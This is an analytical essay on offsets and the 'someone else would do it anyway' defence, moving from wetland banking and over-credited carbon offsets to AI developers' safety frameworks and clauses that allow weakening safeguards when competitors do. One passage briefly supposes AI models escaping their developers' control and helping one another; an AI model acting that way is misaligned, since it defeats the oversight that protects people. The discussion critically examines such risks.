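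Filling a protected wetland in the United States requires a permit, usually from the Army Corps of Engineers. The developer must avoid damage where practicable, minimise any unavoidable damage, and only then compensate for what is still lost by restoring or creating wetland. Many developers compensate by buying credits from a mitigation bank, which restores a large site and may sell its credits in stages as the site passes ecological tests.

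In *Compensating for Wetland Losses Under the Clean Water Act* (2001), the National Research Council reported that permits between 1993 and 2000 let developers fill about 24,000 acres of wetland a year and required about 42,000 acres a year in return, or 1.75 acres for each acre lost. But the council concluded that the programme wasn't meeting its goal of no net loss of wetland functions. Developers had never completed some of the compensation projects, and others fell short of what the permits required.

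Even a finished wetland may be a poor replacement. Using data from 621 wetland sites around the world, David Moreno-Mateos and colleagues found in *Structural and Functional Loss in Restored Wetland Ecosystems* (2012) that restored wetlands functioned 23% less well on average than natural ones, mainly because their soils stored less carbon. At that level, a developer would need about 1.3 restored acres to replace one natural acre. The required 1.75 acres would be enough only if developers completed at least three-quarters of that area.

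### Four ways to overstate a reduction

An offset is additional if the reduction would not have happened without it. Suppose a wind farm would make a good profit from electricity sales alone. Its owners would build it anyway, so a traveller who buys carbon credits from it gives them extra money but doesn't change how much carbon dioxide is in the air.

Leakage occurs when a project moves the harm somewhere else. If a project pays loggers to spare 100 hectares in one valley and they clear 60 more in the next, the project has saved only 40. As Baras points out, preserving one piece of forest doesn't reduce the demand for timber or land.

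Permanence means that the reduction lasts. A forest that burns down ten years after a traveller paid to protect it puts its carbon back into the air. Most schemes hold back some credits as insurance against such losses, but often too few. *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024) cites an analysis of 57 forestry projects that had received, on average, 26.5% more credits than proper insurance would have allowed.

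Double counting occurs when two parties claim the same reduction. If a family with an efficient stove burns less firewood, the stove project and a forest project that covers the same trees can both sell credits for the trees left standing. According to Probst and colleagues, more than half of cookstove projects are in areas where other projects sell credits for preventing deforestation.

Dishonesty can make all of these problems worse, but they also arise without it. A carbon credit represents the difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise, and nobody can observe the latter.

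### Forests that were never in much danger

Many carbon credits come from schemes to protect tropical forests, known as REDD+ (reducing emissions from deforestation and forest degradation). Each credit stands for one tonne of carbon dioxide. To work out how many credits to claim, a project's developers predict how much forest would disappear without it. If they predict a loss of 1,000 hectares and satellites later show a loss of 300, the project gets credit for saving 700 hectares. But if a similar unprotected forest of the same size lost only 370 hectares over those years, the project really saved about 70, a tenth of what it claimed.

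In *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work*, West, Wunder and colleagues (2023) made this kind of comparison for 26 sites in six countries. For each site they built a "synthetic control", a weighted mixture of unprotected areas that matched the site's earlier deforestation and other characteristics. They then compared deforestation in the two after the project began. Only six sites showed evidence of less deforestation than their controls.

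West and colleagues could check the forecasts of the 18 projects that had published enough data. These projects had expected to generate up to 89 million credits by 2020, but only about 5.5 million, or 6%, would have represented real reductions. Buyers had already used 14.6 million credits to offset their emissions, almost three times the 5.5 million.

Verra's *A non-dogmatic critique of West et al. (2023)* (2023) called the study's conclusions "patently unreliable" and complained that the sample covered too few of the 93 registered projects. Verra runs the standard under which the projects sold their credits, so it is hardly neutral. *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects* (2023) also disputed the study. Critics in the industry argued that the global satellite maps used in such studies miss deforestation, and that outsiders overlook local threats to a forest.

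In *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits*, Swinfield, Williams and colleagues (2026) tested the argument about satellite maps. Across 36 projects, a public map showed a median loss of 0.26% of the forest a year, compared with 0.17% on the projects' own maps. When they counted only longer-lasting losses and included degraded forest, the difference was no longer significant. They found no sign that the public map missed deforestation shown on the projects' maps, although they couldn't check this in the areas the projects used for comparison.

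Local threats are harder to rule out. If developers choose forests that are about to face a new road or a land dispute, a comparison with forests that aren't under such threats will make their projects look less useful than they are. In *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects*, Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues (2026) studied 23 projects that together claimed 3.9 times as much avoided deforestation as the evidence supported. They tested how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain the excess. The most important factor they could measure was travel time to the forest. A hidden factor as strong as travel time would still leave 13 of the 23 projects claiming too much, and a factor three times as strong would leave six. Hidden threats may therefore explain the excess claims of some projects, but they are unlikely to explain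 the whole gap.

Swinfield and colleagues also combined six independent evaluations, covering 44 projects. By the evaluations' best estimates, 36 of the projects had slowed deforestation, but the evidence was statistically significant for only 12. In total, the projects issued 10.7 times as many credits as the evaluations supported, with a margin of error from 5.4 to 26.5. The average project issued about four times too many. The overall ratio is higher because nine very large projects issued so many of the excess credits.

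One cause was the choice of comparison areas. The developers of a project in Peru compared its forest with forest just outside the boundary. The outside forest was on average 13.8 hours' travel from the nearest healthcare, a rough measure of remoteness, while the project's forest was 25.5 hours away. People tend to clear accessible forest first, so the comparison exaggerated the risk that the project's forest would be cleared. Developers could also choose among several approved methods of forecasting deforestation, and both they and the certifiers earned more when the forecast was higher.

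These evaluations aren't fully independent, because they share many projects and some authors. *Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is a useful check because it comes from a separate team. The team examined 52 projects in 12 countries, and only 19% achieved the reductions they had reported, according to Down To Earth's *Only 19% of REDD+ tropical forest offsets meet targets*.

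Julia Jones, one of Swinfield's co-authors, says in the University of Cambridge's *Carbon credits have enabled vital protection of tropical forests* that bad credits don't necessarily mean bad projects. This is a fair defence of the people protecting the forests, and a donor might be pleased to have saved 70 hectares. But this defence doesn't help someone who flew because she thought she had paid to save 700 hectares.

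### What if only 16% of the reductions are real?

Probst and colleagues looked beyond forests. They found 14 studies, covering 2,346 projects, that compared carbon projects with a credible estimate of what would have happened otherwise. They multiplied the share of a project that was additional by the reduction it achieved after leakage, then divided the result by the number of credits issued. For example, a stove project might issue 1,000 credits, representing 1,000 tonnes. If the households would have emitted 2,000 tonnes without the stoves but emit 1,400 with them, and another 100 tonnes leak, the reduction is 500 tonnes. If 80% of that is additional, the project has achieved 400 tonnes, or 40% of what it claimed.

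The projects in the analysis had issued 972 million credits, about a fifth of all those issued to date. Probst and colleagues estimate that 812 million of these did not represent real reductions, which leaves about 16% that did. At that rate, a buyer would need 1 ÷ 0.16, or 6.25, credits to get one credit's worth of real reductions. This percentage varies greatly between types of project.

| Type of project | Share of claimed reductions that was real | Claimed units needed for one real unit |
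|---|---|---|
| Destroying HFC-23, a waste gas from making refrigerants | 68.3% | 1.5 |
| Preventing deforestation | 24.7% | 4.0 |
| Destroying SF6, an industrial gas | 16.4% | 6.1 |
| Efficient cookstoves | 10.8% | 9.3 |
| Wind farms in China, forest management in the US | No significant reduction | No number is enough |

The reasons for the shortfall also vary. Chinese wind farms with carbon funding were no less profitable than those without it, so they would probably have been built anyway. Cookstove projects often fall short because of how households use the stoves. In one experiment in India, researchers gave efficient stoves to 96 randomly chosen households out of 187. These households didn't use significantly less firewood than the others, and 40% kept using their old stoves as well.

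Coffield and colleagues (2022) explain in *Using remote sensing to quantify the additional climate benefits* that most forest projects in California's scheme get their first credits largely for holding more carbon than a baseline that depends on the regional average. This attracts owners who were already logging less than their neighbours, because they can sell credits for trees they had no plans to cut down.

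An offset scheme can even create some of the harm it pays people to remove. Some chemical plants produced more of a waste gas because they earned money for destroying it. At Russian plants, waste gas output rose abruptly when operators could earn more credits from it. Some SF6 plants produced up to 85 times the standard estimate.

The 16% figure is only a rough guide. Probst and colleagues counted the wind and American forest projects as achieving nothing, but a study that finds no significant effect may have missed a small one. They also left out double counting and the risk that reductions won't last, and including these would lower the figure. The four-fifths of credits they didn't assess could be better or worse. Romm, Lezak and Alshamsi's literature review, *Are Carbon Offsets Fixable?* (2025), similarly found that the most widely used programmes often overstate their effect by a factor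 of five to ten or more.

### Would buying more offsets solve the problem?

If the average credit delivers 16% of its promised reduction, buying 6.25 times as many would make up the shortfall on average. This works best when every project delivers part of what it claims. If a project instead has a 16% chance of delivering everything and otherwise delivers nothing, someone who buys all the credits from it still has an 84% chance of removing nothing. Spreading the purchase over many projects reduces this risk only if they fail for different reasons, and forest projects that use the same forecasting method may all fail together.

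A high ratio can also drive better offsets out of the market. Suppose a company will pay up to $25 to offset a tonne and has to buy 6.25 credits to do it. It can then spend at most $4 on each credit. That is too little for a developer who needs $10 to remove a tonne of carbon, but enough for the owner of a forest that was never in danger. The share of credits that represent real reductions then falls below 16%, so 6.25 credits are no longer enough. A regulator could avoid this by setting a separate ratio for each type of project, but it would need to know how good each type was.

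An offset may also arrive late or not at all. Suppose the operator of the chemical plant starts emitting now, which adds one expected death a year, and promises a flood wall that would prevent two. The wall will take three years to build, and there is a 50% chance that the money runs out and nobody finishes it. The table gives the expected deaths over ten years.

| | Caused by the emissions | Prevented by the wall | Net change |
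|---|---|---|---|
| What the yearly figures suggest | 10 | 20 | −10 |
| Emissions now, the wall later if it succeeds | 10 | 7 | +3 |
| The wall first, emissions only once it stands | 3.5 | 7 | −3.5 |

If the operator starts at once, the wall has seven years to protect people, but only a 50% chance of protecting anyone. If it works, it would have to prevent nearly three deaths a year to offset the ten expected deaths from the emissions. No wall can do that if only two people a year drown. Even a large enough offset would leave a 50% chance that the emissions cause ten expected deaths and the offset prevents none.

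Building the wall first removes this danger. If the wall fails, the emissions never start, and if it succeeds, everyone who faces the added risk also has the protection. Preventing one death a year would then be enough to offset the added risk. For the same reason, the Clean Air Act's rule on timing is valuable, and wetland banks shouldn't sell all their credits before their marshes have grown.

Even a finished offset may not be additional, because some of its benefits might have happened anyway. Suppose the town would have completed its own wall at the end of the fifth year. The operator's wall then makes a difference for only two years, in which it prevents four deaths, while the emissions cause seven. The wall also has to last as long as the emissions do, and finishing it first doesn't guarantee that.

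### Attempts at reform

Newer rules for forest credits deal with some known faults. They set the baseline using average deforestation across a whole region, so developers can no longer pick a convenient comparison area, and independent analysts calculate it. Swinfield and colleagues welcome these changes but think they aren't enough. The baseline is still a forecast based on the past, and actual deforestation can differ from such forecasts by as much as 100%. A government that expects deforestation to fall anyway would have the most to gain by joining. The researchers want certifiers to issue credits only after comparing each project with similar unprotected forest over the same years.

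This would produce far fewer credits at higher prices, which many buyers may not want. *10 New Insights in Climate Science*, a research summary, describes a study which found that most of the 20 largest corporate buyers between 2020 and 2023 consistently relied on cheap, low-quality credits. Someone who buys a faulty car has good reason to complain, but a company that wants to call itself carbon neutral loses much less from a faulty credit, provided nobody finds out. The people who suffer from the extra warming have no part in the sale.

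Romm and colleagues are more pessimistic about reform. In a statement from Oxford's Smith School of Enterprise and the Environment, Lezak said that 25 years of evidence showed deep-seated faults that incremental changes would not fix. He and Romm make an exception for offsets backed by permanent carbon removal and storage. These offsets are closer to the sequestering that Barry and Cullity defend. Their additionality is also easier to establish, because few people would pay to pump carbon dioxide underground if they couldn't sell the credits.

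Governments are also setting up a central crediting scheme under the Paris Agreement. It has stricter procedures but has started slowly. By April 2026 it had approved only one method, for burning off landfill gas, according to Verra (2026).

### When the total falls but some places get worse

Many pollutants, unlike carbon dioxide, do more harm to people near the source. A trade can therefore reduce total pollution but leave some neighbourhoods heavily polluted. In the 1990s, regulators in Los Angeles let companies earn pollution credits by buying and scrapping old cars. *Pollution Trading and Environmental Injustice* (Drury et al., 1999) describes how oil companies used these credits to avoid installing equipment that would have captured fumes at their marine terminals. The fumes contained benzene, which causes cancer, and drifted over a few mostly Latino neighbourhoods, while the benefit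 of scrapping the cars was spread across the whole region. Drury and colleagues also argue that owners would soon have scrapped many of the cars anyway.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the fumes add 1 in 10,000 to the cancer risk of each of 5,000 neighbours, causing half a case on average. Scrapping cars lowers the risk of 10 million people by 1 in 10 million each, preventing one case on average. The region gains overall, but each neighbour's added risk is a thousand times as large as the reduction anyone receives. The company would have to scrap a thousand times as many cars to cancel the neighbours' added risk. Until it did, they would have the same complaint as the people along Greg's first river.

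J. B. Ruhl and James Salzman (2006), in *The Effects of Wetland Mitigation Banking on People*, found that wetland banking in Florida had moved wetlands from cities to the countryside, where land is cheaper. An acre of marsh may be just as good for birds there, but it no longer protects people in the city from floods.

It is less clear whether pollution markets usually harm poor or minority communities. Lara Cushing and colleagues (2018) found that 52% of the facilities regulated under California's carbon market emitted more greenhouse gas on average after trading began. Neighbourhoods where both greenhouse gases and local pollutants increased tended to have more poor residents and more people of colour. But the market may not have caused these increases, since the economy was also recovering from a recession. Danae Hernandez-Cortes and Kyle Meng (2023) estimated what would have happened without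 the market and modelled where the wind carried the pollution. They concluded that the market had narrowed the gap in exposure between disadvantaged communities and others.

Meredith Fowlie, Stephen Holland and Erin Mansur (2012) studied another Los Angeles market, in which factories traded permits for nitrogen oxides. Emissions fell about 20% more than at similar factories outside the scheme, and the fall didn't differ significantly with the race or income of nearby residents. This market limited total emissions, unlike a pure offset scheme, so the findings don't show that trades like the one at the marine terminals are harmless. But they do suggest that hot spots are a risk of particular trades rather than an inevitable result of trading. Regulators can guard against hot spots by setting a separate pollution limit for each neighbourhood and not allowing polluters to use offsets to exceed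 it.

### Do offsets encourage people to do more harm?

People might also treat an offset as permission to pollute more. Psychologists call this moral licensing, meaning that a good deed makes a person feel freer to do something bad. In an experiment by Sonya Sachdeva and colleagues (2009), students who wrote a story about themselves using flattering words such as "generous" then gave an average of $1.07 to charity, compared with $2.71 for students who used neutral words.

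That experiment had only 46 participants, and later evidence has been mixed. In 2014, Irene Blanken and colleagues reported three failed attempts to replicate findings from the same paper with larger samples. Their meta-analysis a year later combined 91 studies and found a small to moderate effect of 0.31 standard deviations. But journals are more likely to publish positive results. When Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott (2019) corrected for this, one method reduced the effect to 0.18 and another to roughly zero. The laboratory evidence for a general licensing effect is therefore weak.

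Household bills give more direct evidence about offsets. In *Does Absolution Promote Sin?* (2019), Matthew Harding and David Rapson studied Californian households whose electricity company promised to offset all the carbon from their electricity. After signing up, the households used 1% to 3% more. In Memphis, Grant Jacobsen and colleagues (2012) found that households buying the smallest available amount of green electricity increased their use by 2.5%, while those buying more didn't change theirs. These households had chosen to join, so something else may explain part of the increase. The increase also need not be due to moral licensing, because someone who believes that an offset removes the harm from using electricity has less reason to save it.

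An increase of 3% is too small to cancel the benefit of even a poor offset. If a household's emissions rise from 100 to 103 units and 16% of the claimed offset is real, about 86.5 units remain. Its emissions would have to rise by 19% before the remainder exceeded the original 100 units. If the offset is worthless, any increase adds to the harm. We also can't infer much from the household figures about larger decisions, such as whether an airport builds a new runway or whether safety work makes a company more willing to release a dangerous product. If the promise of an offset persuades a company to go ahead with a project it would otherwise have dropped, the offset has to make up for all of the project's harm.

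## Is a risk easier to justify if a more careless developer would create it anyway?

A company that runs a dangerous activity often defends it by saying that if it stopped, somebody else would do the same thing with less care. This replacement argument changes the baseline, so that the company answers only for the risk it adds to what would exist without it. It doesn't remove any risk, whereas even the seller of a bad carbon credit promises to remove some harm. Like a forest credit, the argument depends on a guess about what would otherwise have happened, and the people who make the guess gain if others believe it.

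### George and the weapons laboratory

Bernard Williams gave the best-known example in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George has a new doctorate in chemistry, poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague can get him a post in a laboratory that works on chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The colleague points out that the laboratory will carry on without George. If George refuses, the post will go to a man with no such objections, who will probably pursue the research with more zeal.

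If only results matter, George should obviously accept, because his family would be better off and the weapons would be developed more slowly. Williams thought this answer makes George as responsible for what the other chemist would do as for his own actions, and treats his deepest commitments as just more preferences to add to the total. But he didn't think a person should always refuse. In his companion example, a captain will have twenty captives shot unless a visitor named Jim shoots one of them, and Williams thought Jim should probably do it.

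Jonathan Glover discussed the same excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). He distinguished "someone else will do it" from "my contribution is too small to matter", and argued against the second with a story about a hundred bandits. They find a hundred villagers at lunch, each with a bowl of a hundred beans. Each bandit eats one villager's lunch, plainly harming somebody. The next week, each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. No villager could notice losing a single bean, yet they all go hungry again. Glover held each bandit responsible for his fraction of the harm, which still comes to one lunch.

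Glover had more sympathy for the argument that "someone else will do it", although he thought people who use it often forget side effects such as the example they set. If the result would be the same, anyone who still objects must think it matters who does the deed. Glover found this view in Alexander Solzhenitsyn's Nobel lecture, in which the novelist urged people to take no part in lies even if lies went on ruling the world. Glover was wary of it, because someone who refuses even when refusing makes things worse may be putting their own moral purity ahead of the victims' welfare.

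Derek Parfit offered another answer in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if that act alone changes nothing. In his example, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither shooter made a difference to whether he died, but both acted wrongly because together they killed him. This answer doesn't appeal to personal integrity, and it applies easily to an industry in which every company can say that the others would create the risk anyway.

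George also has a stronger case than most people who use his colleague's argument, because there is only one post and taking it keeps the other chemist out. This matters in the chemical plant example, where the plant's emissions add one unit of risk for each neighbour and a competitor's dirtier plant would add two.

| What the operator does | Each neighbour's risk if it stays away | Each neighbour's risk if it goes ahead |
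|---|---|---|
| Pays the competitor to withdraw, then builds | 2 | 1 |
| Buys the only site, which the competitor would have bought | 2 | 1 |
| Builds next to the competitor's plant | 2 | 3 |

Only paying the competitor involves a second action that could count as an offset, and under Barry and Cullity's Attributional Baseline, the operator gets no credit even for that. Buying the only site puts the operator in George's position. An operator that builds next door can't claim that anyone is safer, only that its one unit looks small beside the two already there. A company that releases an AI model is usually in this last position, because its release doesn't stop a competitor from releasing one too.

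### From emergency exception to general policy

Many AI developers publish safety frameworks, which are voluntary policies on when a model is dangerous enough to need stronger protections. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first in September 2023. According to GovAI, a research nonprofit in London, this version mentioned competitors only when describing an "extreme emergency". If a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help to stop it, Anthropic might loosen its own restrictions after consulting governments. This was a lesser-evil justification, since the danger Anthropic added would have been needed to prevent a greater one.

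In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the exception with a much broader one, which it kept in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). The new exception no longer required a bad actor, or that taking the extra risk help defend against one. It applied if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protections and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic might then lower its own protections, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It promised to acknowledge the overall risk and to press the US government to act.

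The words "about to" create a further problem. Suppose two companies are both approaching a threshold without adequate protections. Each can cite the other's progress as its reason for going ahead, without waiting for the other to do wrong first, and both may be right about what the other is about to do.

Anthropic rewrote its entire Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, it dropped its pledge to stop training if it couldn't be certain a sufficiently capable model would be safe. An executive said it made little sense to make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complained that Anthropic would now release potentially unsafe models if someone else had done so first, and that it had broken promises people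 relied on. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* was more favourable because it considered honesty about constraints better than a promise nobody will keep, but warned that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* once aimed to keep the absolute risk from the company's own models acceptable, whatever other developers did. In version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026 and seems to be the latest, Anthropic explains its move away from this aim as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that society should care about the total risk from all developers, which no single company controls. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.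 It fears a situation in which a careful developer pauses while others press on without strong protections, but says this has not yet happened.

Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as arguing that its own systems pose relatively lower risks, "keeping in mind the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". This definition depends heavily on the word "unavoidably". Anthropic may be unable to prevent a competitor's release on its own, but the competitor could avoid it, and so could the two companies together.

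If Anthropic judges that the industry-wide risk is high and relies partly on marginal risk analysis to go ahead, it must publish four things:

- what it knows about how its models and protections compare with those of competitors
- how the comparison affected its assessment of the risk
- the benefits, if any, of keeping its existing models or advancing the frontier
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

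If the analysis plays a "major role" in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees meant to hold the company to its public mission, must both explicitly approve the risk report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can approve it. Anthropic also promises to admit when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if its marginal contribution to those risks is small.

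These requirements improve on the 2024 clause because readers can check the argument, and the executives who want to release the model are not the only people who approve it. But Anthropic itself decides whether the industry-wide risk is "high" and whether the comparison played a "major role".

### When Anthropic promises to wait

In Appendix A of the policy, Anthropic makes three commitments that depend on its competitors. A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research plausibly accounts for much of a doubling in the pace of AI progress.

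| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has contained catastrophic risk | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction in risk, and delay as needed until it does |
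| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The table omits the case that the replacement argument is about, in which competitors are close behind and their protections are weak. Anthropic would then have no commitment to delay. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, and since April 2026 it has stated explicitly that it may do so. Anthropic would therefore be relying on its own judgement when commercial pressure is greatest.

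The commitments may soon matter. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models of mid-July 2026 were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). On 9 November, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model had not crossed the threshold. The next day it stated in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had seen in current ones (Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). A highly capable model may therefore be close, but the promise to delay applies only if there is also clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one. That evidence will be hard to find because several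 companies release similar models within months of each other.

### OpenAI and the other developers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) allows the company to lower the safeguards it requires of itself if another developer releases a model with "High" or "Critical" capability without comparable safeguards. "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and "Critical" capability could open new ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the other developer's release and its lack of comparable safeguards, and judge that lowering its own won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are more protective.

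OpenAI (2026) still described this framework as the foundation of its approach in May. By August, it was rewriting the document as its models approached or crossed the old thresholds, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described stricter reviews and new safety cases. No finished replacement seems to have appeared, so the 2025 clause apparently still applies.

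The duty to stay more protective than the competitor prevents a race to the bottom only if companies judge each other accurately. Suppose two developers both start with protections rated 10 on some scale. Each underrates the other's by 2 points and aims to stay 1 point ahead of what it sees. The first sees an 8 and drops to 9. The second then sees a 7 and drops to 8. The decline continues, while each believes it is the more careful of the two. OpenAI's demand for rigorous confirmation is supposed to prevent such mistakes, but whether it does depends largely on how well the company can confirm anything about a competitor.

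GovAI counted thirteen published frameworks in October 2025 and found that at least six referred, openly or by implication, to risk relative to competitors. These six came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Google DeepMind argued that some protections lose much of their social value unless the whole industry adopts them. Microsoft compared its models with tools already available, including models that anyone can download. Amazon made a similar comparison with publicly available research and tools, which might include other models.

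Meta's test came closest to Parfit's case of the two gunmen. It counted a model as critical only if a catastrophic scenario would not happen without that particular model. Taken literally, the test would count neither of two equally dangerous models as critical, because each would make the other unnecessary for the catastrophe. GovAI notes that it's unclear how Meta applied the test in practice.

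Comparisons with a baseline are common in other industries, but GovAI finds it unusual to use a competitor's product as the baseline. For example, it can't imagine an airline persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

### Three things a developer must establish

According to GovAI, a developer must establish that the other model has crossed a dangerous capability threshold, that it lacks equivalent protections, and that the developer wouldn't meaningfully increase the total risk by relaxing its own protections.

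It is difficult for a developer to compare the risks of its own model with those of a competitor's. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 with stronger protections because it couldn't yet tell whether the model was capable enough to require them. A competitor's model is harder to judge, since public test results may be incomplete or exaggerated. Companies also keep some protections secret, and outsiders can't always infer them from how a model behaves.

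Mistakes are also likely to be in the direction of relaxing safeguards, because commercial pressure may lead a company to overrate how dangerous a competitor's model is and underrate the competitor's protections. Having several competitors increases the risk, since misjudging one is enough to invoke the clause. If a company has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that any given competitor is dangerous and poorly protected, and its errors are independent, then with five competitors it has a 41% chance of making that mistake at least once (1 − 0.9⁵).

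Even with perfect information, total risk stays the same only under certain conditions, which depend on the kind of harm. For example, a terrorist seeking help with a biological weapon gains nothing from a second unprotected model if he already knows about the first, can easily switch to it, and can't do more with both together. GovAI doubts the first two conditions and thinks the third is unlikely to hold because different models have different strengths. The terrorist might also choose a famous model over an obscure one that would help him more.

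The number of accidents depends on how many people use a model. Suppose that without a certain safeguard, bad medical advice seriously injures one user in a million each year. A competitor with 10 million users drops the safeguard and injures ten people a year. If a company with 300 million users then does the same, it injures 300 more people a year, and it could have prevented those injuries by keeping the safeguard, despite the competitor's carelessness.

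A model that escapes its developer's control can do harm without a user. GovAI points out that if two models each have a 1% chance of doing this, the probability that it happens could be double what it would be with only one of them, and that escaped models might help one another.

Companies could also erode safety standards without misjudging anything. If one developer abandons a protection, the others might all follow, so the least responsible company would set the standard for everyone. Or they might all relax their standards a little at a time. If five companies each treat an extra 0.1 percentage points of risk as negligible, and each makes one such change a month, they would together add about 6 points in a year. This is the splitting problem again, but the steps are now spread across companies, so limiting each company's total wouldn't solve it.

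### Five developers at 1% each

Suppose five developers each run an independent 1% risk of causing a global catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them causes it is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%. If one developer withdraws, the chance falls to 1 − 0.99⁴, or 3.94%, so each developer adds about 0.96 percentage points. Each can truthfully say that most of the danger would remain if it withdrew, and can call its own share small.

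But 0.96 points is almost as much as the full point the developer would add if it were the only one, so the presence of the other four reduces the risk it adds by only a twenty-fifth. Its share looks small only in comparison with the larger total that the other developers create. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, 0.96 points amounts to about 77 million expected deaths.

The comparison changes when the risks are very high or have a common cause.

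| Five developers | Total risk | Risk if one withdraws | What that one adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent risks of 1% each | 4.9% | 3.94% | 0.96 points |
| Independent risks of 50% each | 96.9% | 93.75% | 3.1 points |
| A 1% chance of a flaw in a method they all use, which makes all five systems fail | 1% | 1% | 0 points |

If each of the five developers has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, a developer that would add 50 percentage points of risk by itself adds only 3.1, because the others would almost certainly cause the catastrophe anyway. Holding developers responsible only for the risk they add therefore makes it easier to excuse joining an industry the more reckless that industry is. If all five instead share a flaw that has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, none of them adds any risk, so nobody is responsible for a risk that they could remove by all stopping together. Two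 other views are more plausible than holding nobody responsible. Glover's method of dividing up the harm would assign 0.2 points to each developer, and Parfit would say that each takes part in a set of acts that together endanger everyone.

Some critics reject marginal risk altogether as an excuse for endangering people. If a virus laboratory has a 1% chance of starting a pandemic every month, discovering that another laboratory is just as careless surely doesn't entitle it to carry on. Leaks from the two laboratories would be largely independent, so each laboratory adds almost its full 1% to the total risk. The objection is weaker when the danger comes from something being available. GovAI mentions that scientists may reasonably see little added risk in one more laboratory studying a virus that many already hold, though such laboratories work under strict regulation. Similarly, a model that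 gives away a recipe anyone can already find adds very little risk. The objection is therefore strongest when the excuse is applied to accidents and loss of control.

GovAI also describes a worker who spends time at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each company could argue that he would have fallen ill without its asbestos, since the other four also exposed him. Courts in some countries would still hold every company liable. An AI developer could be in a worse position than these companies if it recognised a danger, protected people against it and then withdrew the protection because a competitor had none. It could hardly claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

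### Would the world be less safe if the careful developer stopped?

A developer can argue that its withdrawal would do harm, rather than that its share is small. This is its strongest defence, and Anthropic's main one. Anthropic argues that if a careful company paused alone, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), says he helped to found Anthropic on the theory that its existence could lower the total risk from AI. He calls a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

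If that is true, the developer is like George keeping a more zealous chemist out of the post. It depends on how much more dangerous the others would become. With five developers at 1% each, one company's withdrawal leaves the world less safe only if it raises the risk from each of the other four by more than about a quarter, to above 1.25%. That might happen if they took on its customers and researchers or faced less pressure to be careful. If the company's own risk is only 0.2%, the threshold falls to about 1.05%, an increase of a twentieth. A developer that is much safer than its competitors therefore has a much better argument for staying, so somebody else needs to verify that it is safer.

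A developer that uses this argument to justify staying in the field also needs evidence about how it affects the other developers. Amodei says that when recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. This is one executive's account, although the spread of safety frameworks after 2023 gives it some support. But bad practices can spread too. Anthropic broadened its competitor clause in October 2024, and by the following April the other five companies on GovAI's list had published comparable language. The dates don't prove that anyone copied Anthropic, but they are a reason to consider its harmful influence as well as its good influence.

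Amodei admits that being ahead, which gives his company more influence, "also accelerates the field". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that this is the main fault in the strategy, because Anthropic's racing induces others to race. If so, the danger from competitors isn't a fixed baseline. Suppose a developer with a risk of 0.2% has, by competing, raised the risk from each of four others from 0.8% to 1%. The combined risk is 4.1%, but without that developer it would have been 3.2%. Its presence adds nearly a full percentage point, about five times what its own systems contribute. Withdrawing today might not undo the effect, but a company that helped to start a race can't treat it as something that happened independently of its own choices.

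Finally, showing that the world is better off with a company than without it doesn't show that the company must stay at the frontier. The evidence also has to rule out options short of a complete halt. The company could keep selling its existing models and use them for safety research without building stronger ones. It could also slow down, or promise to stop if named competitors stop too. It would lose little by making that promise if they refused.

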